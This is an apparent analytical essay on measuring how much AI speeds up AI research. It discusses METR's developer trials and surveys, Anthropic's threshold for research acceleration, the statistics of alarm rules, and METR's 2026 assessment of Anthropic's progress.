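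Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Algorithms then improve 2 to 3 times as fast only if researchers work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra thinks the speedup researchers would need at Anthropic today may be about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but calls this very uncertain.

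The same reasoning works in the other direction. A factor of 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms normally contribute between half and two thirds of progress, which gives the following estimates:

| Speed-up in all of a researcher's work | Speed-up in finding better algorithms | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
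| 9x | 3x | 2x to 2.3x |

The square root is an assumption, and the table would look quite different if computing power were a tighter limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent events are evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. But this does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

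The participants in METR's trials also differed from researchers at AI companies. They mostly fixed bugs and added features in open-source projects, using models that anyone could buy. Researchers at an AI company get stronger models before the public does, so AI may help them more. They may also spend more time waiting for training runs, which AI does not shorten. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, so a trial of open-source developers gives only a rough idea of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company.

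### Speed and value

The time saved on a task is also weak evidence of whether the task was worth doing. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours in a week on work that AI doesn't speed up and 2 hours having AI build a data dashboard, which would have taken 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 58 hours, so the speed-up is 58 ÷ 40 = 1.45x. But if the dashboard is only as useful as 4 hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week's output is worth 42 hours of that work, a gain of 42 ÷ 40 = 1.05x.

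METR asked about both quantities in its 2026 survey of technical workers. The median speed-up was 3x, but three differently worded questions about the value of people's work gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR asked one of these questions about three dates, and the medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, but harder for people to judge. It looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they corrected, or overcorrected, for METR's earlier finding that people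 overestimate AI's benefits.

Trials have a milder form of the same problem. When developers list their tasks knowing they might be allowed to use AI on some of them, they may include work they would not have bothered to do by hand. METR acknowledges that this makes the results of both its trials harder to interpret.

### Anthropic's threshold

The best-known warning threshold for AI research acceleration is in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as achieving two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

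The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic also states that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, as the conversion above shows.

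Because the alarm depends on what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, it can come before faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, which happens only after the underlying research is finished. Relying on expectations also makes the alarm harder for outsiders to check, since they would need to see the company's forecasts.

### Which end of the interval should count

A regulator could set the alarm at a lower threshold, for example when a trial shows that AI makes people 1.5 times as fast. By the conversion above, overall progress would then be only slightly faster, which leaves time to respond. Because the trial result is uncertain, the regulator also has to decide whether to raise the alarm only when the whole confidence interval is above 1.5x, when the estimate is, or as soon as the upper end is.

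The table shows how often each rule would set off an alarm if the trial were as precise as METR's first:

| True speed-up | Lower end above 1.5x | Estimate above 1.5x | Upper end above 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | under 1% | under 1% | 19% |
| 1.4x | under 1% | 19% | 86% |
| 1.6x | 13% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1.8x | 64% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2x | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Alarms in the top two rows are false. Waiting for the lower end of the interval to reach 1.5x avoids nearly all of them but misses a true speed-up of 1.6x seven times out of eight. Using the upper end rarely misses one but gives many false alarms when the true speed-up is just below the threshold. If the speed-up grows from 1.2x to 2x within a year, the upper end typically reaches 1.5x about three and a half months before the estimate does, and the lower end about three and a half months after it. An alarm based on the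 upper end could therefore roughly offset the time it takes to publish a trial.

The choice also affects how large a trial a company would want to run. With only 10 developers, as in the returning group of METR's second trial, the lower end would not pass 1.5x until the estimate reached about 2x, so a company that wanted to avoid an alarm could keep its trial small. If the upper end counts, the same small trial sets off an alarm about one time in five even when AI has no effect, so the company has a reason to pay for more precision. The second incentive seems better, because the company has the money and participants for a larger trial.

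A regulator can also start from the harm done by each mistake. If missing a real acceleration is k times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the speed-up exceeds the threshold is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). For k = 9, that is 10%. In a trial as precise as METR's first, and with no other evidence about the speed-up, an estimate of about 1.36x would be enough to justify acting. The required probability could be lower for responses such as ordering another trial than for limits on automated research, where a false alarm does much more harm.

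### What the trials would have triggered

METR's published results make it possible to check what these rules would have done:

| Result | Estimated speed-up (95% interval) | Alarm at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, July 2025 | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) | none |
| Second trial, new developers, February 2026 | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) | none |
| Second trial, returning developers, February 2026 | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) | only if the upper end counts |

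METR's trial gave no warning in July 2025, and that was probably correct. In August 2026, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress it saw in 2025. The slowdown in METR's trial is consistent with that, although the trial involved different people using public tools.

In February 2026, by contrast, the trial gave almost no sign of the unusually fast progress that METR later estimated Anthropic had been making since October 2025. METR thought the trial's estimates were probably lower bounds and expected the bias to get worse as AI improved. The only possible warning was the upper end of the range for a group of 10 developers, which was high largely because the group was so small.

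None of the three rules accounts for selection effects. A workable alarm therefore needs a rule for failed trials, which could otherwise be mistaken for reassuring ones. If too many developers decline to take part or withhold tasks, the regulator should record that it has no measurement and look for other evidence at once.

METR's survey gave a stronger signal a few months later. Respondents reported a rise in value from 1.3x to 2x within a year, which suggests that AI's contribution was growing quickly. But they gave both figures at the same time, so the reported rise depends on how well they remembered the previous year. Few of them worked at the companies that build the leading models.

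### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest outside warning so far came from METR's investigation at Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica also lists staff surveys. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It neither asked for nor was offered access to unreleased models.

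The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

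Most of the METR team settled on an estimate of about twice the earlier pace, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so people who saw only public models had a weaker warning.

METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so whether the result counts as an alarm depends on which figure is compared with the threshold. The estimate and the lower end are below 2, and the upper end is above it. If we read the interval as a rough probability range, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. A regulator that considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would act at any chance above 10%.

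Anthropic's August report shows the weakness of relying on the estimate alone. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic said the factor could plausibly exceed 2, and calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but the public version gave readers the impression that the threshold was still some way off.

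On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed another passage. It had originally warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and in the amended filing it admitted that this had already occurred.

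### Did a randomized trial contribute?

None of the evidence METR has described publicly is a randomized trial. METR lists training measurements, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts and staff interviews. Bot Mutiny, Lorica and Brinsa do not mention a trial in their published accounts either.

Outsiders still can't completely rule out an internal experiment, because the "AI speedup analyses" on METR's list could in principle include one. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from what METR could publish, saying the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

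### What caused the faster progress?

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. It is hard for anyone else to improve on these judgements without the redacted evidence.

The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused it. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's later one looks similar. Each company's progress sped up once, by about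 a factor of 2, so Anthropic may just have gained from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

The data also allow for a mixture of causes. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. After interviewing the people behind Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in an earlier part of that jump to human research without significant help from AI (*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*).

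These objections concern the cause more than the pace, and METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. The cause matters for an alarm because a one-time improvement in training ends on its own, whereas acceleration caused by AI can lead to further acceleration. A benchmark trend can't distinguish between the two, but a randomized trial can at least measure how much AI speeds people up.

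### Trials as a check on faster indicators

METR's trials failed as an early warning. By the time the acceleration came, the second trial had already lost too many developers and tasks to detect it. The evidence that persuaded METR came from benchmarks, company records and interviews, which were quicker to collect and more directly about Anthropic.

The trials have been more useful for judging other evidence. In May 2026, METR used its research on miscalibrated answers to criticize the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, and asked for indicators that would give earlier notice.

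It is harder to turn a trial into a numerical correction. Developers in the first trial believed that their time ratio was 0.80 when it was 1.19. One could say that the true ratio was 1.49 times what they believed, or that it was 39 percentage points higher. For those developers the two corrections are identical, but they diverge widely for larger claims:

| Self-reported speed-up | Corrected by the same ratio | Corrected by the same number of points |
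|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (first trial) | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 3x (METR's 2026 survey) | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 12x (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 8.1x | 2.1x |

The 12x figure comes from informal polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. A true speed-up of 8.1x would be enough, by Cotra's reasoning, to roughly double Anthropic's progress, whereas 2.1x would account for only a small part of the acceleration. One trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools isn't enough to show which correction is right, or whether either still applies.

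People can also use an old trial to dismiss a new signal. A comment on *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic report in which power users of a new model reported a median speed-up of 2x. The commenter did not believe the figure, because METR had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That is a good reason for doubt, but it becomes weaker with every new generation of tools, so researchers need to repeat the calibration of self-reports as well as the trial itself.

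### The missing trial inside a lab

Defenders of trials can reply that nobody is known to have run one on the people who mattered. METR tested open-source developers with public models, so its results could give only a rough indication of how much unreleased models help Anthropic's researchers. The second trial's failure shows that this recruitment method stopped working, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company randomly assigned some of its employees' tasks to be done with or without AI.

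Such a trial could be small because the plausible answers are far apart. With as much scatter as in METR's first trial, about 25 tasks would be enough to distinguish a 4x speed-up from a 2x one. If each task took a working day without AI, the AI-free half would take roughly 100 hours, or about $50,000 at $500 an hour. Covering different kinds of research and allowing for differences between people would require more tasks, but the cost would still be trivial for Anthropic.

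The result would help show what caused the acceleration. If AI made researchers only twice as fast across all their work, Cotra's model would predict progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, and other causes would have to explain the rest of the acceleration. If AI made them 8 times as fast, the model would predict progress about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. Day-long tasks would still leave out much of the slower work of choosing research directions, so the trial would need interviews or time records to show how much of the job those tasks represent.

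Anthropic would have to agree to the trial and to publishing the result. It has shared a lot of internal data with METR but redacted most of what METR found most useful. The average speed-up across a couple of dozen tasks would reveal little about how to build a better model, so the company would have a weaker case for keeping it secret.
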